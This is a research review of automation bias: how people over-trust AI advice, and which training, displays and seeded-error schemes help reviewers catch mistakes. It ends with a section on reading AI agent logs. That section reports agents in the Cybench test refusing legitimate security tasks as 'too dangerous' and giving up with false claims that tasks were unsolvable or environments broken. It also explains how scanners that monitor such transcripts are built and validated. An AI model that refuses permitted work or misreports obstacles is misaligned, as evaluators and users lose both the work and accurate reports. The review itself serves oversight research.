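Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for hiding the system's answer at first. In the studies they reviewed, people relied more on a recommendation if they saw it before forming an opinion. Those who formed an opinion first tended to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately.

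Judging first doesn't remove the system's influence, however. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms themselves and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. So if a reviewer records a first answer and then confirms it with more confidence, an office can't assume that the reviewer looked at the case again.

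Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also had people answer first and then gave them a way to check the AI. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In their two studies, participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question on their own, questioned a language model about it for as long as they liked, and then answered again. When asked directly, the model answered three of the four questions correctly.

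Participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's direct answer. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

Questioning the model helped some people. On average, participants moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several separate questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose wrong answers were consistent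 with one another.

Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though not reliably more accurate overall. The result is promising for reviewers, whose job is to find the model's errors, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

People in the second study had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions of the same sort, each shown with an AI's answer and reasoning. They could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, but couldn't use other AI tools. Half also got a list of points to look up, which the AI had written to help them check its answer.

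The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They would have done no worse by accepting every AI answer, since 75% of those were right. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those than for the right ones. The same pattern appeared in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

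Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more sure of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This is plausible because a wrong answer usually contains some true statements. But the study doesn't isolate the cause. On a difficult legal question, the sources that are easiest to find may point to the wrong answer. The failure of the list is also weak evidence about better guidance, because experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to help.

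A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but this spread is consistent with the idea that seeing the AI's answer brings the accuracy of both good and poor researchers closer to the AI's.

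Both models date from 2023. A newer model would probably be right more often, so deferring to it would make more sense on average, and people would have less reason to look for its remaining errors.

These results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised by Recchia and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while people and AI together did better at creating content. This may be changing, since the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

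### When explanations help

Many systems display reasons for their answers because designers hope people will notice when the reasons are bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with used-car prices. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. A language model had assessed every listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. Its overall advice was right for 75% of the listings.

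Each participant saw one of four displays. The plainest gave only the overall advice. The others added the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both.

| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
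| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw the richest display made more correct decisions than those who saw the plainest, but they also caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. They had simply become readier to agree with it. If overriding wrong advice counts as a hit and overriding right advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.3 for the plainest display and 0.4 for the richest. In both cases people could hardly tell good advice from bad. (The reviewer imagined earlier has a d′ of about 2.2.)

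Agreeing with the AI more often improved these participants' results, because they were less accurate than the AI. By the figures in the table, the richest display leads to more correct decisions as long as the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. A buyer might welcome that, but an organisation that relies on a person to catch the AI's errors would catch fewer of them after paying for the better display.

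The separate assessments affected people's decisions only when they agreed with each other. Participants then followed the advice more often, as if the agreement confirmed it. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its assessments agreed or conflicted. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring conflicts, and the study can't show whether people would use disagreement that really was a warning sign.

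Earlier research found similar effects from explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite evidence that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can check a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. However, one study they describe found that inconsistencies within an explanation helped by making people rely less on wrong answers.

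Sánchez's more basic objection is that the explanations software generates after a model has produced its answer are approximations, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without making a wrong answer easier to spot.

A description of the system as a whole can be more useful than a reason for one decision. Ziadeh and Knoche found that telling people about a model's training data or its most heavily weighted variables helped them avoid over-trusting predictions in some studies, but only gave them more to read in others. It tended to help people who worked with tables of figures, because they couldn't easily see how the data led to the prediction, while people who worked with text or images could usually look at the material themselves. A benefits reviewer falls between the two, because the log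 consists of figures and codes but the case file may contain a lease that settles the matter.

### Whether experts over-trust less

Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (The counts are approximate because the paper lists one study twice and its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.) Five of the studies that found bias used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant expertise unfamiliar work, such as having medical students label articles by topic. Three tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

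On this evidence, Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias reported in the literature comes from participants who had little reason to try. That is a fair criticism of many experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation. The radiologists in the mammography experiment and the NHS readers were doing the kind of reading they do at work, and even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If low motivation caused the bias, bonuses should also reduce it, but they made no clear difference in the emissions task or in the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies.

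Experience seems to protect people somewhat from over-trusting AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each group supplied only 30 ratings per condition, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

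The two radiology experiments may also differ in how easily a reader could check the AI. An expert can look at a marked aneurysm on the scan and disagree, but a BI-RADS category is a judgement about the whole image, so checking it means redoing most of the reading. This difference would also explain why people in the emissions task caught most typing errors but missed most errors of definition. Nobody has tested this explanation across these experiments, but it suggests that it is more practical for an office to ask whether its reviewers can check this kind of decision from the information they have than whether they count as experts.

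People over-trust advice from other people too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

Experts can also trust a system too little. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half with access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions. A campaign that only taught reviewers to distrust AI could make under-trust worse.

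### When a system's accuracy changes midway

The mammography and emissions experiments both included a sudden change in the AI's accuracy, although neither was designed to measure how quickly people notice one.

In the mammography experiment, the AI's first ten suggestions were all right, but only 28 of the next 40 were. If the readers could tell that the early suggestions were right, they had good reason to trust the AI at first, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time gets ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The later drop would have been hard to notice from how often they disagreed with the AI. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, so they disagreed with about 20% of right suggestions. At that rate, they would have disagreed with two of the first ten. Among the next 40, they would have disagreed with about six right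 suggestions and corrected two wrong ones, for a total of eight, which is also 20%.

When the AI went from perfect to wrong in 30% of cases, an inexperienced reader's rate of disagreement with it might not have changed. This assumes that whenever a wrong suggestion led readers to a wrong grade, they chose the grade the AI had suggested. For very experienced readers, the same calculation gives a rise from 18% to 26%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in so few cases. People who accept a system's errors don't count them as errors, so they have little evidence that it has got worse.

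In the emissions experiment, half the participants first saw three correct figures and the other half saw three wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, three of them correct, so the AI's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% for one group and rose from 0% to 43% for the other. The two groups' answers to those seven figures hardly differed. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have checked each figure afresh, or may have arrived with beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change.

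An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021), which Beck and colleagues cite, found instead that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three figures may have been too few to build up the same trust.

The emissions experiment can't show how quickly people adjusted, because the software didn't record the order in which each person saw the last seven tables. Someone who became suspicious after the first wrong figure would look the same in the data as someone who did so after the fourth. Neither experiment tested a way to help people notice the change, such as a running count of errors or a message that the system had been updated.

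### From live advice to reading a log

In all of these experiments, people could see AI advice while they answered a question or assessed an image, so none tested people reading a log of decisions that a system had already made.

A log reader may have less to work with than the participants in these studies. The radiologists had the mammogram, and the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study could keep asking the model questions until it contradicted itself. A reader can't question a finished log. If it leaves out the claimant's household size, the reader has to find the case file or assess the decision without that information.

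An auditor may also see that a colleague has already confirmed the decision. Since advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as human or AI, the colleague's confirmation could make the auditor more likely to accept the system's answer. Or the auditor might look harder if the colleague took only four seconds to confirm it. An experiment could test this by showing auditors the same wrong decisions with and without the colleague's confirmation.

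In other ways, a log reader is better placed than the participants in these experiments, who worked through one case at a time. A log reader can sort the rows, compare similar claims and see when the model version changed. This might make a change in the system much easier to notice, though perhaps not for a reader who trusts the system and never sorts the rows.

The error rates are another reason not to apply the percentages to log reading. The AI was wrong in 25% to 57% of the scored cases in the mammography, emissions, question-answering and car-price experiments. An auditor reading a log in which 2% of the decisions are wrong will usually read dozens of correct ones before reaching the first mistake, and none of these experiments measured how much attention the auditor would still be paying by then.

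## Experiments on training reviewers

Someone who has watched a system get dozens of cases right has little reason to check the next one carefully. An obvious remedy is to let people experience the system's mistakes before they start work. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tried this in a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft.

### Meeting the system's failures in training

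In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking the aid competed with other work.

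All the students first practised finding faults by hand. On a second day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults. In the test afterwards, the aid correctly handled the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

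| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Experiencing missed alarms in training therefore reduced omission errors, at least at first, but made no difference to commission errors. The students who had experienced them looked up about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with 14 in the other group. But once the aid had made a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it. In a 2006 experiment by the same team, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch more closely when no alarm was showing.

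In the invented benefits office, a trainee who practises only on wrongful refusals might likewise get better at checking refusals but still trust the payments, which the system makes without human approval.

The students who had only heard the warning almost caught up by the second miss, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. So in this experiment the training mainly spared people one mistake. That could help a lot in an office, where reviewers may never discover their first mistake. A missed fault in the simulation pushed the cabin's readings out of range, but a claimant who has wrongly lost housing support may not come back.

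These figures are rough because the groups were small. The researchers excluded one student, and the 80% and 18% correspond to about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect on commission errors.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) studied commission errors in a larger group of 88 engineering students. Again the researchers warned everyone to cross-check the aid. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the working session was false. The aid then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. Of the 44 students who had seen a false diagnosis at the start, 2 (4.5%) followed the one at the end, compared with 9 (20.4%) of the other 44. Whether students had seen 5 or 20 correct diagnoses made no reliable difference.

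A single bad experience was apparently enough to make people more careful, but they could also tell when they had made a mistake, because the simulation's alarm light stays red if someone orders the wrong repair. A benefits office reviewer who confirms a wrongful refusal gets no such signal, so a trainer would have to tell trainees which of their confirmations were wrong.

Of the 11 students who followed the last false diagnosis, six had not looked up everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but when the researchers questioned them afterwards, four couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Telling these students to open every reading wouldn't have helped. A record of their clicks wouldn't have revealed the problem either, so a trainer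 who wants to detect it has to ask students what the readings were.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In the same year, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This conclusion conflicts less with Manzey's own experiments than it seems to.

The experiments support the review's conclusion that neither instructions nor training prevents the bias. Everyone in the 2008 experiment had heard the warning, and most of those who got nothing else overlooked the first fault the system missed. Of the students who had experienced missed alarms in training, some still overlooked that fault and most followed the false diagnosis.

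The disagreement is over whether training can reduce the bias. The review's conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect, because commission errors fell from about 20% to 4.5% after one early failure. An office deciding whether to pay for training will mostly want to know how much it reduces the bias, and it can't learn that from a statement about prevention.

### Twenty hours of AI literacy

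AI literacy courses teach people about AI in general instead of drilling them in one system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

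The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations, and could also use conventional reference sources.

Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for proposing sensible next steps.

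| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, because NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

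The trial compared wrong advice with right advice among physicians who had all taken the course. It shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25.

### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information misleads doctors, so the lower scores may have nothing to do with automation. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same wrong recommendations from a human colleague. The trial also had no group working without advice, so part of the gap in scores may be the benefit that the first group got from sound recommendations on those three cases.

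Other evidence supports the objection. In the labelling experiment described earlier, wrong advice misled physicians about equally whichever label it carried. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point changed their answers about as often when a human analyst advised them as when an AI did.

If the objection is right, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for what happened in the trial, but the patients would be no better off. The objection matters more for deciding what to teach. If people tend to accept any plausible wrong advice, a course on how language models work may not address the main problem. Reviewers would benefit more from practice checking claims against the case file, including their colleagues' claims.

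Other research on AI literacy is inconclusive. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and prompting to protect them from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The chatbot then repeated people's wrong rankings back to them less often, but their errors still got into its advice. When that happened, people did worse on the final task. A reviewer who asks a chatbot about a log entry could have the same problem if the question contains a wrong assumption.

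*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a preprint with a less encouraging result, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025).

### Warning colours

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the results of three language models from different families.

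The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or large. The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so its result doesn't show that the display recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial. Physicians got the benchmark figure and the colours together, so we can't tell whether the figure helped.

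The display is decision support, which is different from skill. Reviewers have to work out which recommendations deserve suspicion, and the colours helped them do this. The colours might prompt a physician to check one case without making them better at spotting a similar error in the next. The trial compared the groups while one of them could see the colours. To test for skill, the researchers would have to remove the colours after some practice and compare the groups on new cases.

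Physicians could also come to depend on the display. If the three models that produce the rating make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the display will show a reassuring colour, and a physician who has learned to look closely only at cases with warnings will miss the error. A display like this may still be useful, but an office that wants to know how skilled its reviewers are should also test them without it.

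### Cadets and medical students

The West Point study offers some evidence that a longer education protects people. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, within seven or ten seconds. After answering, the cadets usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

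On the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials, so whatever helped the cadets reject wrong advice didn't make them more likely to accept right advice.

The comparison is limited because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the public had more reason to take advice. More of the cadets had studied science or engineering (59% vs. 36%), and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

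Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, and people's knowledge and opinions of AI, and still found that cadets made fewer errors. But they couldn't adjust for everything that leads someone to apply to a military academy and get in. They suggest that the academy's training in decision-making and AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that the AI training helped, because people who knew more about AI and had more experience of it were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

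Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, ran a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. The pilot had no comparison group of students who hadn't heard the lecture, so its results can't show whether the lecture helped.

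It did show that people are poor judges of whether AI has helped them. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the chatbot as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seemed to know that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. A supervisor who asks reviewers how much the system sways them will therefore learn little about which decisions to recheck. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion, where students could at least learn where they went wrong.

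### Seeded errors with feedback

Airports build this kind of feedback into the job. "Threat image projection" software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the weapon was artificial, whether or not they caught it. Screeners can thus practice on targets they would otherwise almost never see, and their employer has a record of how many they catch.

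An office could train reviewers by planting errors in decision logs and telling them soon afterward which ones they missed. The Berlin experiments offer some support for this, since the students trained in 2008 encountered planted failures and got feedback. Visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues also offer some support, since they included short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback.

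*EduPanel* (2026) gives an idea of how many seeded errors experts might catch. It seeded errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, half that of the reviewer imagined earlier. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something.

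Most experts also didn't act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. An office that trains people to spot errors should therefore check whether they act on them. The experiment only tested the experts, so it can't show whether practice would have raised any of these figures.

The choice of seeded errors strongly affects reviewers' scores. People in the emissions task caught far more typing errors than errors of definition, so an office that seeded its queue with typing errors would get scores that overstate its reviewers' skill. The office also has to mix in correct decisions, make sure that no seeded decision takes effect, and leave the seeded cases out of its error statistics.

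Seeding also raises the prevalence of errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong and the office adds three seeded errors to every 100 cases, the prevalence rises to about 5%. Reviewers may catch more errors just because errors have become more common. The benefit would be real, but it might disappear when the seeding stops.

Seeded errors also make it practical to test whether training works. Suppose untrained reviewers catch 50% of errors and the office hopes training will raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs about 90 seeded errors for trained reviewers and another 90 for untrained ones. It needs more if a few people review most of the errors, because one person's results tend to be alike. Without seeding, if 2% of cases contain errors, each group would have to read about 4,500 cases to encounter 90 errors.

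### Deciding before seeing the answer

Ziadeh and Knoche's review favoured having people form an opinion before they see the system's answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a feature of the task that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises the research on people and then tests language models in a similar way, also favours this approach.

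*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, measured how AI feedback affected participants who had already interpreted the images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 points. The cadets and medical students also answered first, and some of them still switched to a worse answer. These before-and-after figures show how much harm remains when people answer first, but not how much greater it would have been if they had seen the AI's answer at once.

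*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures two kinds of mistake separately in people who check an AI's plans and drafts. Over-reliance is failing to detect errors in faulty output, and under-reliance is doubting or correcting sound output. A trial in which reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer needs both measures, because someone who sticks to a wrong first answer would score well on over-reliance and badly on under-reliance.

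Logging a reviewer's first answer, given before the score appears, would also let a supervisor count how often reviewers moved from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score. The invented log lacks this answer and records only whether a reviewer confirmed or overrode a refusal.

### How long the gains last and how far they carry

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, one early failure by the aid affected people's checking throughout the two-hour session. Students who had experienced the failure looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap didn't reliably shrink. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, so people's stated trust in a system may be a poor guide to whether they still check it.

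Two hours is short compared with months in a job. Reichenbach and colleagues assume that people who skip a check and suffer no harm become more likely to skip the next one. A reviewer whose mistakes rarely come to light would have that experience constantly, so there is good reason to expect the benefit of training to fade, though the experiment doesn't show how quickly.

Bahner and colleagues also found that practice with missed alarms didn't help people handle false diagnoses from the same aid on the same day. They consider this partly good, because people were distinguishing between a function that had failed and one that hadn't, but they conclude that training should include failures of every function. Practice on one version of a benefits model probably won't prepare reviewers for the different mistakes of the next version.

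### A training sequence

The evidence supports roughly the following sequence for someone who will review the benefits office's log. None of the experiments above tested the whole sequence or tested any of its steps on decision logs.

1. The trainee decides old claims from the case files, without seeing the system's score, until they can pass a test. The Berlin experiments began with similar practice, but every group received it, so its own effect is untested.
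2. The trainer explains what the system does and warns that it makes mistakes. This can be brief, since a warning on its own did little in the 2008 experiment.
3. The trainee reviews cases that include every kind of error the office wants to catch, with feedback after each batch. The Berlin experiments support this for missed alarms and false diagnoses. It is untested for inconsistency and drift, which trainees would have to practise on matched cases and on several weeks of figures.
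4. The trainee records a decision before seeing the system's answer. Experiments support this as a way to reduce over-reliance, but whether people keep up the habit once the software stops requiring it is untested.
5. On some practice cases, the trainer asks what the lease or payslip said. This is meant to catch people who look without seeing, and it is untested.
6. Once the trainee is at work, the office keeps adding seeded errors and sound decisions to the queue, with prompt feedback. The search experiments give some support for this, but how many errors to add is untested.
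7. The office tests the reviewer again after a month and after each change of model, with any warning colours switched off. The timing is a guess. If the office trains half its reviewers first, chosen at random, and gives both halves the same seeded errors, it can also find out whether the training was worth the time.

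## Reading the logs of AI agents: procedure and reliability

A reviewer in the invented benefits office can read a row of the log in under a minute, but an AI agent's log can run to thousands of steps. An organisation that uses agents every day soon has more logs than its staff can read, so reviewers read some transcripts closely, search the rest with software and check a sample of the results. Much of the published advice comes from people who test AI agents and want to know whether they can trust the test scores.

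### From a low score to a rubric

Dubois and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the testing organisation METR and elsewhere. Their guide has seven steps: define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is an automated search of logs for a pattern, using keywords, rules or a language model. The guide's worked example is Cybench, a cybersecurity test with 40 tasks. In each, an agent must solve a security challenge to find a hidden string of text called the flag.

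The purpose was to find out whether anything had gone wrong with the test itself. For that, the researchers first had to know how it was set up. The agents could run commands and Python code, could submit as many answers as they liked, and knew that they were solving cybersecurity tasks but not that this was an evaluation. The researchers then put the logs into a searchable database and removed empty and incomplete runs. (Someone investigating crashes would have to keep those.)

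Scores were unexpectedly low, so in the third step the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway through. A refusal and a failed attempt both score zero, so anyone who saw only the scores would probably have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

To see how common refusals were, the researchers built a scanner that searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but when they checked by hand, they saw that models refuse in many ways and that some clear refusals contained none of these words. A longer list would help only until the next model phrased its refusals differently. Such a scanner can also raise false alarms, since an agent may write "sorry" after a typing mistake and carry on.

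By now the researchers could ask whether agents were failing because they refused, instead of asking more generally whether the test had worked. They wrote a rubric with four categories and gave it to a language model.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes an earnest attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses to some extent but still makes real progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
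| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

The model had to read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and found that it sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading the agent's attempt. They rewrote the instructions to prevent this. The guide also recommends making a scanner cite the passage it relies on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. It further recommends adding an "other" category for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

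To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged), and its maximum is 1. The scanner also chose the right category out of the four 99% of the time.

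Yet when the researchers looked through these nearly perfect results, they found behaviour that their definitions didn't cover. Some models had given up, claiming the task was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. A high F1 score means that the scanner applies the rubric as the researcher does, but the rubric may still be incomplete.

The researchers added these cases to the definition of "indirect refusal" and ran the scanner again on the same 400 transcripts. They report that the new wording helped, but a fair test would have needed fresh transcripts. The scanner might also now count it as a refusal when an agent accurately reports a broken environment and stops. Someone would have to check whether the environment was really broken to tell such a report from a refusal.

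The example is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. The paper names two different models as the scanner, and its figure of 400 transcripts is larger than the share the researchers say they set aside for validation, which was a quarter of the 1,247 in the database.

In the last step, the researchers counted refusals for each model. They could also have rerun the tasks that agents had refused, or tested statistically whether agents refuse some tasks more often than others.

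### Which transcripts to open

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts at random and choosing others because they look informative. When an agent succeeds in suspiciously few steps, it may have found an unintended shortcut. Runs that stop close to a message limit may point to a faulty tool or a badly designed task. Cases that barely passed or barely failed are worth reading because a small change in the grading could reverse the result. Tasks on which the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails are also worth reading, as are cases in which a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones.

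Reviewers sometimes need to read more cases of a particular kind than a random sample would include. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, a random sample of 40 would contain about two. A reviewer who needs to know how the chatbot handles crises should add more crisis conversations, but exclude the added ones from any estimate of how common crises are.

Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some, or only the five messages on either side of a point of interest. They may then miss the cause of a failure, because the last error in a transcript is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises readers to attribute a failure to the earliest fault that the log supports as a cause, which someone who has read only the end can't do.

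A reader who searches a log only for error messages may miss most failures. In the multi-agent systems tested in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures raised no explicit error. In these cases the systems finished normally and gave plausible-looking answers, and someone had to inspect the output to see that the answers were unusable.

Reviewers also have to sample the logs that a scanner didn't flag, to estimate how many problems it missed. Suppose a scanner flags 50 logs out of 1,000, and a reviewer confirms that 45 of them contain the problem, so 90% of the flags are correct. The reviewer then reads 200 of the 950 unflagged logs and finds the problem in four. That suggests about 19 cases among all 950, so the scanner caught roughly 45 cases out of 64, or 70%.

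A reader must read more logs to discover specific types of failure than to discover broad categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories, which it divided into 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to include all 11 categories and about 81% of the specific types. Samples of 500 included about 95% of the types, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. The rarest types included misreading a tool's output and refusing to revise a view. These figures count the types in runs that had already been labelled. A reader without a list of types might see the only example of a rare one and not recognise it as a type.

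### Faults in the test

Kirgis and colleagues summarize good practice in four principles, which overlap with the seven steps but focus more on what the reader wants to conclude.

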